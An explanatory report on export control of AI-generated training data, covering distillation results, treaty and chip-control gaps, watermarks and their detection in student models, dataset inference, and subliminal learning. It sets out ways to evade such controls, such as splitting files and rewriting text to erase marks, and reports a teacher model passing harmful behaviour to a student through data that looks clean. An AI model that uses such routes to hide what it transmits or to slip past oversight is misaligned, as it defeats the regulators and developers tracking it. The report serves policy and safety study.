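# Controlling the Cross-Border Movement of AI-Generated Training Data

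## What AI-generated training data is and why a border matters to it

AI-generated training data, or generated data for short, is text, code or task records that an AI model has written and a developer uses to train a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learned from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, software and the answers of paid annotators. Models now write much of what developers add after that first stage, especially worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. Generated data is stored in ordinary computer files, usually with no mark of where it came from, and anyone who holds a file can send it abroad. Governments already license the export of weapons blueprints; the United States does so under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Whether they could do the same for generated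 data depends a good deal on how it is made.

### How one model's answers train another

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (short pieces, about four characters of English on average), measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce text, which does not change the weights. Most of the trouble at borders arises because generating data is inference, while learning from it is training.

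*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes how the company produced one set of training data. Its engineers gathered prompts and had a model write several answers to each one, with a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working) before every answer. Fixed rules checked the answers where possible, and a second model compared the rest with reference solutions. The engineers kept only correct answers and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Creating the set took about 5,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing), which DeepSeek priced at $10,000, excluding the cost of building the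 model that wrote the answers.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on the file, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. It often transfers a lot of ability.

Other recipes differ. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes five traces for each problem and a small verifier model that passed 459,600 problem-solution pairs. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 1.2 million examples, with up to sixteen answers to a question. They also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found that none improved the trained model significantly. So checking answers is optional, and a legal definition that required it would miss some useful data.

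In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a training record as a problem, the model's behaviour, feedback on that behaviour, and metadata on the record's origin. They urge developers to publish the name of the generating model and the filters used, but senders don't have to keep those fields.

Some records are rollouts, each covering one attempt by a model at a task. For a software agent, a rollout may include commands, tool results and mistakes as well as text. *SKT* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards each failed rollout and restarts the agent in a clean workspace. The first attempt to pass two validators becomes a training example.

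Rollouts also drive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. The model tries a batch of tasks, a checker scores the attempts, the trainer updates the weights, and the updated model tries the next batch. Much of this training is inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that the attempts run on the same inference software as a deployed model. Generating them took 49% to 58% of each training step in their own measurements, and over 90% in some earlier studies with long outputs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a ratio of one unit of training computation to four of inference for a model trained on scattered machines.

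### The gap in an agreement that limits only training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps), require approval for those above 10^22, and leave current models in use. It defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Using an existing model to write a million worked solutions does not optimize any parameters, so it would not count as a training run. A state could generate the solutions on its permitted chips and send the file to a country outside the agreement or to a hidden facility. Whoever trained a model on the file there would need less computing power of their own, because part of the computing would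 already have been done on the permitted chips.

Training the largest of the six models, which has 70 billion weights, on two or three passes over DeepSeek's file takes roughly 4 or 5 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is below the draft's threshold for monitoring. The file itself took 5,000 GPU hours to create, or about thirteen days on sixteen chips. The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip similar to the ones DeepSeek used.

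Distillation mostly copies ability that already exists, so an agreement against new and stronger models could perhaps allow it. The case for allowing it is weaker if the recipient is a party that was not supposed to have the ability. Generating data with a good checker can also improve a model beyond its starting ability. DeepSeek trained one version of its model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

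Reinforcement learning is harder to split across a border than training on a saved file, because the rollouts should come from a recent version of the model being trained. Rollout generation and training can still run separately. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system with the trainer on one set of GPUs and the rollout generator on another, where the generator may keep using a slightly outdated copy of the model. A finished corpus crosses the border once, in one direction, but this setup has to send updated weights back to the generator repeatedly, which is a lot of traffic to hide.

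US chip export controls have already faced a version of this problem. Nvidia's H20, a chip suited to inference, was once mostly exempt from them. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* objected that such chips generate synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning, and that the controls were written when inference mattered little to building a leading model. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* similarly objected that the rules targeted training and overlooked inference.

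Technical limits can also miss generated data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest capping the bandwidth between groups of chips so that inference tokens get through but the far heavier traffic of training does not. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate about 10^11 bytes a second for training and 10^6 for inference. The cap separates the two activities well, but generated data consists of inference tokens, so the cap lets it through. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference.

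### A chip and a file compared

Plans to control AI usually start with chips because the supply chain is narrow and the chips are expensive and hard to make. Scher and colleagues propose that each state keep a register of its chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and give fourteen days' notice before moving any chips. Hardly any of these conditions or measures apply to datasets.

| | AI chip | Generated dataset |
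|---|---|---|
| Size | Hardware that needs a server, power and cooling | Tens of gigabytes; fits on a memory stick |
| Cost of one more | About $31,000 for an H100 in 2025 | Close to nothing |
| Serial number | Usually | None, and light editing makes a copy look new |
| At customs | Freight that an officer can open | Can cross by network and meet no officer |
| Makers | Very few, with Taiwan's TSMC in the lead | Anyone who can run a capable model |
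| After the handover | The giver no longer has it | The giver still has it |

The last row probably matters most. Inspectors can use a register to find missing chips, because a chip that has left one site must be at another. They can't detect a copied file this way, because the original stays where it was. Chips still get smuggled, and Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* cites a 2023 estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smugglers could be taking up to 12,500 a year into China. But a smuggler who wants twice as many chips has to take the risk twice, while a dataset only has to be smuggled once because it can then be copied.

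The row on makers needs a qualification. A government could watch the few companies that run the very strongest models, but watching only them would miss weaker models that can be better teachers. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the tests in question.

An illustrative calculation shows how small the files are. Take 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each:

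- 800,000 × 8,000 = 6.4 billion tokens
- 6.4 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 25.6 billion bytes, or about 26 GB
- 25.6 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 million bits a second = 2,048 seconds, or about 34 minutes

The connection in this example runs at 100 Mbit/s, an ordinary speed for an office or home. Plain English text takes about four bytes per token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider two bytes reasonable after compression, which would halve both the file size and the transfer time.

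Real datasets fall in the same range. DeepSeek's averages imply a dataset of 4.3 billion tokens, which would take up 17 GB and cross in 23 minutes on the same assumptions. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a set of 536,258 much shorter examples, with about 906 million tokens for the model to learn from, which would cross in five minutes. Forgather's documentation page *Open Thoughts* lists the public OpenThoughts dataset as a download of about 28 GB in 120 files. The weights of DeepSeek-R1, at two bytes each, take up about 1.3 TB, some fifty times the size of the illustrative corpus.

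### The legal vocabulary

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a listed item, program or piece of information goes to a foreign country or person. What counts as an export depends partly on how the law is written. A US bill that Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed would widen the definition to include remote access to computing power, so renting chips to a foreign customer could require a licence even if the chips don't move.

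A deemed export is the disclosure of controlled information to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export. If a corpus were controlled, showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office could require a licence. A catch-all control requires a licence based on the end use or end user, even if the item is on no list. This suits files that are hard to describe in a list, but it relies on the exporter knowing who will use the file and what for.

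Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Onward transfer happens when the first foreign recipient of data passes it to someone else. Because files are easy to copy, onward transfer is at least as worrying as the first transfer, and the original sender may never learn of it. Whether generated data meets the legal tests for controlled information at all is a harder question, and the answer depends on the wording of the American rules.

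### Three aims that pull apart

Governments seldom restrict technology for one reason. When the White House proposed worldwide limits on AI chips in January 2025, it appealed to "national security and economic strength" (Crouse, 2025, *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*). The Council on Foreign Relations has argued against chip sales to China, citing Chinese military AI, the American technological lead and competition for American companies. Mixing these aims does little harm in chip controls, because refusing a licence serves all of them, but it matters which aim a government has in mind when it restricts generated data.

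Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands. A single leaked copy may defeat this aim completely, and free publication is the worst kind of leak. A rule based on this aim would have to bind allies and domestic researchers as well as rivals, and it would restrict data according to what a model can do after training on it. Such a rule would probably leave most generated data unrestricted, since material such as school algebra problems poses no danger.

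Protecting a commercial advantage requires much less strict controls. A company or country that wants to stay ahead benefits from every month it delays its rivals, so it can tolerate some leakage. Contracts, customer checks and blocked accounts may be enough, and it can sell the data if the price is high enough. But the restriction would cover ordinary material, including good solutions to routine office tasks, because that is where the commercial value lies.

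Privacy rules protect the people whom the data describes. Lavoy (2024), in *Addressing the National Security Risks of Bulk Data*, complained that policy had largely overlooked cross-border flows of training data. Executive Order 14117, the American order on bulk data that he examined, covers health, financial, genetic and location records and other personal information, but not code. A corpus of solved programming problems might contain nothing personal, in which case privacy rules would not apply to it, however much a model could learn from it. Li and colleagues warn, however, that reasoning traces can leak private details, so privacy rules are relevant to more training data than this example suggests. Removing those details resolves the privacy concern, and the file can then go anywhere with its value for training more or less intact.

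## How much ability a small dataset can carry

Controlling generated data is worthwhile only if the data makes a real difference to whoever receives it, and how tight the control must be depends on how little data is enough. Researchers have measured this difference in distillation experiments by comparing a student model's test scores before and after it trains on a teacher model's answers. Four experiments from 2025 used the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and every answer is a whole number, which makes marking easy.

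### Four experiments on one exam

DeepSeek trained its six students on the 804,745 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME, and a Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. The teacher scored 79.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 9.3%.

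Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted to know how few training examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU hours, and raised its score from 26.7% to 50.0%, although only 53.6% of the answers in the set were correct. The score rose to 56.7% when, at test time, software blocked the model from stopping as it was about to end its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". Gemini itself scored 60.0%.

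An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the run's 7 GPU hours amount to at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/400 of the amount at which the draft agreement on superintelligence would require approval.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, 817. The team started from tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. Human experts and models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the candidate solutions, so some of the dataset may be human-written. The team favoured solutions that devoted most of their length to the difficult steps and included frequent checks of the results. The score of the student, again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

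Guha and colleagues studied the effect of dataset size on a smaller student model with 7 billion weights. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of their recipe at a time, and tested the best recipes on datasets of 316 to 31,600 examples. Scores rose strongly with size. Training on the full set of 1.2 million examples raised the student's score from about 15% to 69.0%. Their earlier releases had reached 14.3% with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000 and 60.7% with about a million, but the recipe also improved between releases, so size explains only part of the increase.

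| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Examples | Cost of training the student | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's set | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 804,745 | Thousands of GPU hours (estimate) | Roughly 17–27% (instruct version), then 72.6% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 7 GPU hours | 26.7%, then 50.0% |
| LIMO | Several models and human experts | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | Probably close to s1's | 16.5%, then 57.1% |
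| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | Thousands of GPU hours (estimate) | About 15%, then 69.0% |

The estimates scale up from the 394 GPU hours Muennighoff and colleagues took to train their student model on all 59,000 examples. Small differences between rows mean little. The s1 and LIMO teams started with the same model, but their scores for it differed by ten points, probably because one team used the model's single most likely answer and the other averaged its scores over sixteen varied attempts. The gains of 23 to 54 points are too large for this difference in scoring to explain.

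### Selection and volume

Training on a thousand examples can also fail to improve a model. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other sets of 1,000 from their pool of 59,000. The student scored 36.7% after training on a random thousand. It scored 26.7%, the same as before training, when the thousand were spread evenly over the subjects without regard for difficulty. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, a score statistically indistinguishable from the one achieved with the chosen thousand, and required 56 times as much computing.

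A bad dataset can even make a model worse. When Ye and colleagues trained their student on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to careless reasoning in the solutions. In another test, they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality. Training on the best grade gave a score about 15 points higher on the AIME than training on the worst. Guha and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared sources of programming questions. With 31,600 questions from each source, the student's average score was 17.2 points higher with the best source than with the worst.

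The volume of data still matters. A 32-billion-weight student trained on DeepSeek's large set performed much better than those trained on the small sets, although a stronger teacher accounts for some of the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether training on 1,000 examples could ever match that result. A small student also seems to need far more data than a large one. The 7-billion-weight model reached only 14.3% with the 17,000-example set from the company Bespoke Labs, whose own 32-billion-weight model reached 63.3% with the same set.

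### What the student already knows

The 817 examples in the LIMO file teach a student model little of the competition mathematics it can do afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student already has the ability, because it saw huge amounts of reasoning in its original training, and that the examples only activate it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiment, describes the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. Ye and colleagues hold much the same view, and put the mathematical text in the training of Meta's Llama 3 at 3.7 trillion tokens. Their own training run cut examples off at 16,384 tokens, so the LIMO file supplied at most about 13 million.

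They also tested how much the result depends on what the student already knows. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same design and number of weights as their usual student, but Alibaba trained it on less and poorer mathematical text. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. On an easier set of 500 competition problems, the gap was 34 points. This is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways, but the gaps are hard to explain without a strong dependence on prior knowledge.

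The file contains only part of the ability, but this is limited reassurance for export control because the rest is freely available. All the students in these experiments are open models whose weights anyone can download, so a recipient who lacks the background knowledge can usually get it without a licence. If better pretraining lowers the number of examples a student needs, each new open model makes small files more useful.

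### Narrow gains

The gains can be uneven. DeepSeek's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, but it was not a better model overall. It scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9% on graduate-level science questions, and 16.9% to 32.9% on programming problems. The 32-billion-weight student was more balanced, but it still trailed its teacher by 7 to 9 points on each of these tests.

Most of the documented uses in China are narrow as well. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI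 agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to do this coordination. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a Chinese team can keep the answer to one expensive query to an American model and use it repeatedly.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on a small set of mathematical answers affected its performance outside mathematics. They selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 that contained signs of reflection and self-correction, and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these examples, and three experts rated its answers to 100 general questions, half from each of two collections. Average ratings rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one collection and from 77.2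 to 87.2 on the other. Factual accuracy stayed near 10% on a hard English test and fell from 69% to 63% on a Chinese one, partly because the model had started to invent search-engine results. The model seems to have learned a way of working through questions but no new facts.

The gains from a small dataset aren't always narrow, though. LIMO's training file contained no Chinese problems, yet training on it raised a model's score on a Chinese mathematics competition from 27.3% to 75.4% and its science score from 48.0% to 66.7%. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on the 114,000-example OpenThoughts set, its science score fell from 48.0% to 42.9%. How far a skill spreads therefore appears to depend on the file too, so a regulator couldn't safely infer it from the file's labeled subject.

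### How close a copy gets to the original

The Shanghai paper claims in its subtitle to surpass o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. That result came from a separate run on tens of thousands of examples, after which the student model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the actual teacher was o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview. The teacher solved 21 of the 30 problems, far more than the student.

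The evidence suggests that a student model usually doesn't surpass its teacher. Reuters likewise concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Huang and colleagues go further and argue that a student can never truly surpass its teacher. That is probably too strong, because Guha and colleagues report a student that surpassed its teacher in legal reasoning, and a developer can always continue training after distillation.

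Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters collected show that the practice is common, but not how much of the progress it explains, because that would require knowing how good the same models would have been without it.

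### Why reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts

A saved dataset is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, and the reason lies in the arithmetic. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 answers to a question and a checker gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

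Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

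The useful questions are therefore those the model sometimes gets right, and this set changes as the model improves. The calculation also compares the current model's probability of writing an answer with that of the version that wrote it, so answers from a different model are poorly suited to it. For this reason, DeepSeek's engineers used each answer only once. Last month's rollouts can still serve as examples to imitate, but they can't replace fresh attempts.

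A small model may learn more from imitating a stronger model than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both methods on the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The reinforcement learning run took over 10,000 steps with 512 answers each, or more than five million attempts. Distillation still scored higher on every test reported, including the AIME (72.6% versus 47.0%) and programming problems (57.2% versus 40.2%).

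The comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher model. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, compared with 5,000 on creating the dataset. Whoever receives the file gets much of the benefit of that training without repeating it, which is perhaps the best argument for treating such a file as sensitive.

The two methods also work in sequence. AceReason and Skywork-OR1, two projects outside DeepSeek, applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model. In a comparison by Guha and colleagues, this raised the model's average over twelve tests from 42.9% to 52.9% and 51.6% respectively. Their own OpenThinker3, trained only on saved traces, averaged 55.3%, so a better file alone gave slightly better results than an older file followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still expects that going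 beyond present limits will take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A recipient with plenty of chips could train on the file and then continue with reinforcement learning, while one with few chips would probably not reach the teacher's level.

### Which datasets would be worth controlling

On this evidence, most generated data isn't worth reviewing for an export licence. The files that matter contain full reasoning traces on carefully chosen problems that available open models can't yet solve, in a field where those models already have the background knowledge. The traces also have to come from a better model than any the recipient can run. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that Muennighoff and colleagues soon replaced their Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and got a better student model. After that, an American ban on exporting the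 original s1 file would have achieved nothing, because R1's weights were public and anyone could generate the improved version.

A recipient with chips could use a set of hard problems with a reliable automatic checker to produce its own rollouts, even if the set contained no model-written answers. DeepSeek found that its reinforcement learning depended heavily on the quality of the checking. None of the experiments here tested files that supply facts missing from public text, or dangerous skills such as designing pathogens. The Shanghai result suggests that reasoning traces from one field won't fill gaps in factual knowledge, so a file meant to fill them would have to contain the missing facts.

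File size is almost useless for judging how much ability a dataset can carry. At four bytes a token, the part of the LIMO file that the student saw is at most 54 MB. At the 8,000 tokens per example assumed earlier, the s1 set would be about 32 MB and would take under three seconds to send over an ordinary office connection. A one-gigabyte threshold would miss both by a wide margin. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover an enormous amount of harmless data, and a sender could evade it by splitting the file. Counting examples fails too, since 817 of them raised a student's score by 40 points and 100,000 lowered it by 10.

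A regulator mainly wants to know how much a file improves a model. For a small file, an agency could measure this in a few GPU hours by training a standard student model on the file and testing it before and after. But the result depends heavily on the choice of student. A Qwen1.5 student trained on the LIMO file scored 10%, so an agency that used Qwen1.5 as its standard might well have cleared the file, while a Qwen2.5 student trained on the same file scored 57%. Any clearance would hold only until someone released a better base model, and by then the file could be anywhere.

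## Attempts to mark and trace generated data

An agency that has ruled on a dataset will want to recognise it later. Unlike a chip, a dataset has no serial number, and anyone can delete a label. Researchers have therefore put marks into the wording, where they survive copying. Testers can sometimes find the same marks in a model trained on the text.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to tilt the draw:

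1. Software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, here a quarter of all tokens, and a "red" list. The split changes with the previous token.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token as usual.

If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a bonus of 2 changes their probabilities to 88% and 12%. But a red word with a probability of 99.9% only drops to 99.3%, so the watermark rarely disturbs words that have to be right.

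Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector repeats the splits and counts green tokens. Text by someone who doesn't know the key should be about a quarter green, and the test statistic z measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green list's share of the vocabulary. One of the paper's examples has 36 tokens, of which 9 should be green by chance and 28 are:

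- Excess: 28 − 9 = 19
- Standard deviation: √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.6
- z = 19 ÷ 2.6 = 7.3

The odds of that happening by chance are below one in a trillion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000.

Datasets are easier to test than essays because z grows with the square root of the length. If 26% of a million tokens are green instead of 25%, z is 23. A detector can therefore find a faint mark, or a strong one in a small part of the file, provided it counts repeated phrases only once.

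Code and mathematics leave a model fewer free choices, which weakens the mark. Long reasoning traces seem to have room for it all the same. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, marked mathematical traces with several watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in its Gemini models. A typical single trace with the SynthID mark had a p-value of about 10^-14. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no mark.)

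### What the mark identifies

Text watermarks came into wider use in August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID for the company's new Claude models. It leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged and uses a key, instead of ordinary random numbers, to choose between words when several would fit. Around 190 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice on such marks. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held off marking ChatGPT's text because of worries about false positives and competition.

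Claude's watermark indicates how likely it is that Claude contributed to a text. Unlike a serial number, which distinguishes one chip from another of the same type, the watermark can't be traced to a customer or a conversation, according to Anthropic. Data generated by a customer with an export licence carries the same mark as data generated by a customer without one. Some experimental watermarks carry a longer message, which could in principle include a customer number, but this would reduce privacy.

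Open models, including good teacher models such as QwQ-32B, are a bigger problem for an export rule. The software that samples tokens adds these watermarks, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them with software that doesn't. A government could try to mark the data after it is generated. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines this approach, in which a second model rephrases existing text and adds a watermark as it writes. But this works only for files that someone hands over, and rephrasing might spoil carefully written solutions.

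### Traces in the trained model

A student model trained on its teacher's text may also pick up the teacher's preference for green words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, under Kirchenbauer's watermark. They then trained the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples, and called the marked text "radioactive" if it left a detectable trace in the student.

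The ordinary watermark test is weak here because the student learns to prefer green tokens only after word sequences it saw in training. When the team had access to the student's weights, they fed marked text through it and checked whether it predicted green tokens too often. When they had access only through an API, the paid connection through which outsiders query a model, they sent roughly 10,000 prompts and scored only the tokens in the answers that followed sequences common in the teacher's text.

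| Tester's access to the student | Tester has the text it trained on | Tester has only similar text from the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked: p < 10^-30 | 5% marked: p < 10^-5 |
| API only | 1% marked: p < 10^-10 | About 10% marked: p < 10^-5 |

The right-hand column shows the realistic case, since a smuggler won't hand over the file. The trace was fairly durable. When the team trained a student a second time, on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10^-15 to 10^-8, which is still strong evidence. The test is easy to get wrong. The prompts contain marked text, so the team had to leave out any token in an answer that followed a word sequence already in the prompt. Without that step, the API test wrongly flagged a student that had never seen marked text, with an average p-value below 10^-30.

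The mark always weakens as it passes from teacher to student. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which z fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the student's. How much survives depends heavily on the watermark's window, the number of previous tokens that determine the split. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 200,000 marked answers from the Chinese model GLM-4. With a window of one token, the inherited mark was unmistakable. With a window of three, they couldn't find it in a million tokens of the student's output, because each longer sequence appears too rarely in the training data for the student to learn what should follow.

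They also found that rewriting the training text weakens the inherited mark and can erase it. When one student trains on text from several teachers, the teachers' marks can collide, which matters because vendors mix their sources.

In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues tested watermarks with a three-token window, and all of them survived distillation, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' findings. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on only 2,000 to 2,400 traces, about the size of the small files that raised scores on the AIME. Sander and colleagues detected their own watermark with a p-value of 3.7 × 10^-110. But they had the student's weights and the exact traces it had trained on, while Pan and colleagues had only the student's output. Even a very small file can therefore leave a detectable watermark in a model, but the tester may need both the file and the model to detect it.

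A newer method gets much further with an API alone. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, compare the suspect model's answers with fresh text from the teacher, written once under the real key and once under each of many decoy keys. They pass every set of texts through one small "probe" model and calculate how training on that set would change its weights. After subtracting what unmarked models have in common, they check whose change most resembles the suspect's:

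p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ (number of decoys + 1)

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible value is 0.001. The team ran the test on 1,200 student models distilled on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them with a one-token window and 45% with a three-token window, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the 2024 method. Compressing the student model or training it further with reinforcement learning didn't hide the trace, though further training on clean text can weaken the signal an API test detects.

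Those rates are good enough to justify opening an investigation, but not to settle it. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 models, 20 of which were trained on text marked with the three-token window. It would catch about nine of the 20 and miss about eleven. It would also wrongly accuse about one of the developers of the other 980 models.

A mark may pass to a student model even if the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers, and these scores are enough to pass on a detectable pattern in how the student answers. A file of rollouts graded by a model could therefore also leave a trace in a model trained on it.

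### Testing for an unmarked dataset

If nobody marked the data, a tester has to look for signs that the student model was trained on particular texts. Membership inference tests one text at a time. A model tends to predict text from its training set slightly better than other text, so an unusually good prediction is evidence that the text was in the set. This evidence is weak for large models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites an earlier result that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing as the training set grows. Sander and colleagues got very strong results from membership inference on their small student models, but only when they had both the weights and the exact training text.

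Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many texts to test whether a developer used the dataset as a whole. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a trusted arbiter, such as a law-enforcement agency, runs the test with access to the model's probabilities. The 2025 method needs only the model's answers, but it has an exception for developers who train on less than half of the dataset.

Its inventors argue that such cases no longer count as dataset inference, but they may be the norm for generated data. Muennighoff and colleagues chose a thousand examples, under 2% of their pool, that worked about as well as the whole pool. A recipient who uses only the best part of a smuggled corpus gets most of the benefit and falls well outside the method's range. A tester could test for the chosen examples alone, but it would be hard to guess which ones they were.

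### What reading the file can miss

An inspector with a copy of the file could also read it, or have a model read it. This would catch a file of pathogen designs, but it won't catch everything that a student model learns from the data.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything other than numbers, which removed 23% to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining data. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more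 often than before training. Broadly harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a preference through ordinary sentences. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased 1,000 statements on unrelated subjects, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 when the statements insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, so this is not a dependable way to pass on a trait, but a person reading the file would have found nothing wrong with it.

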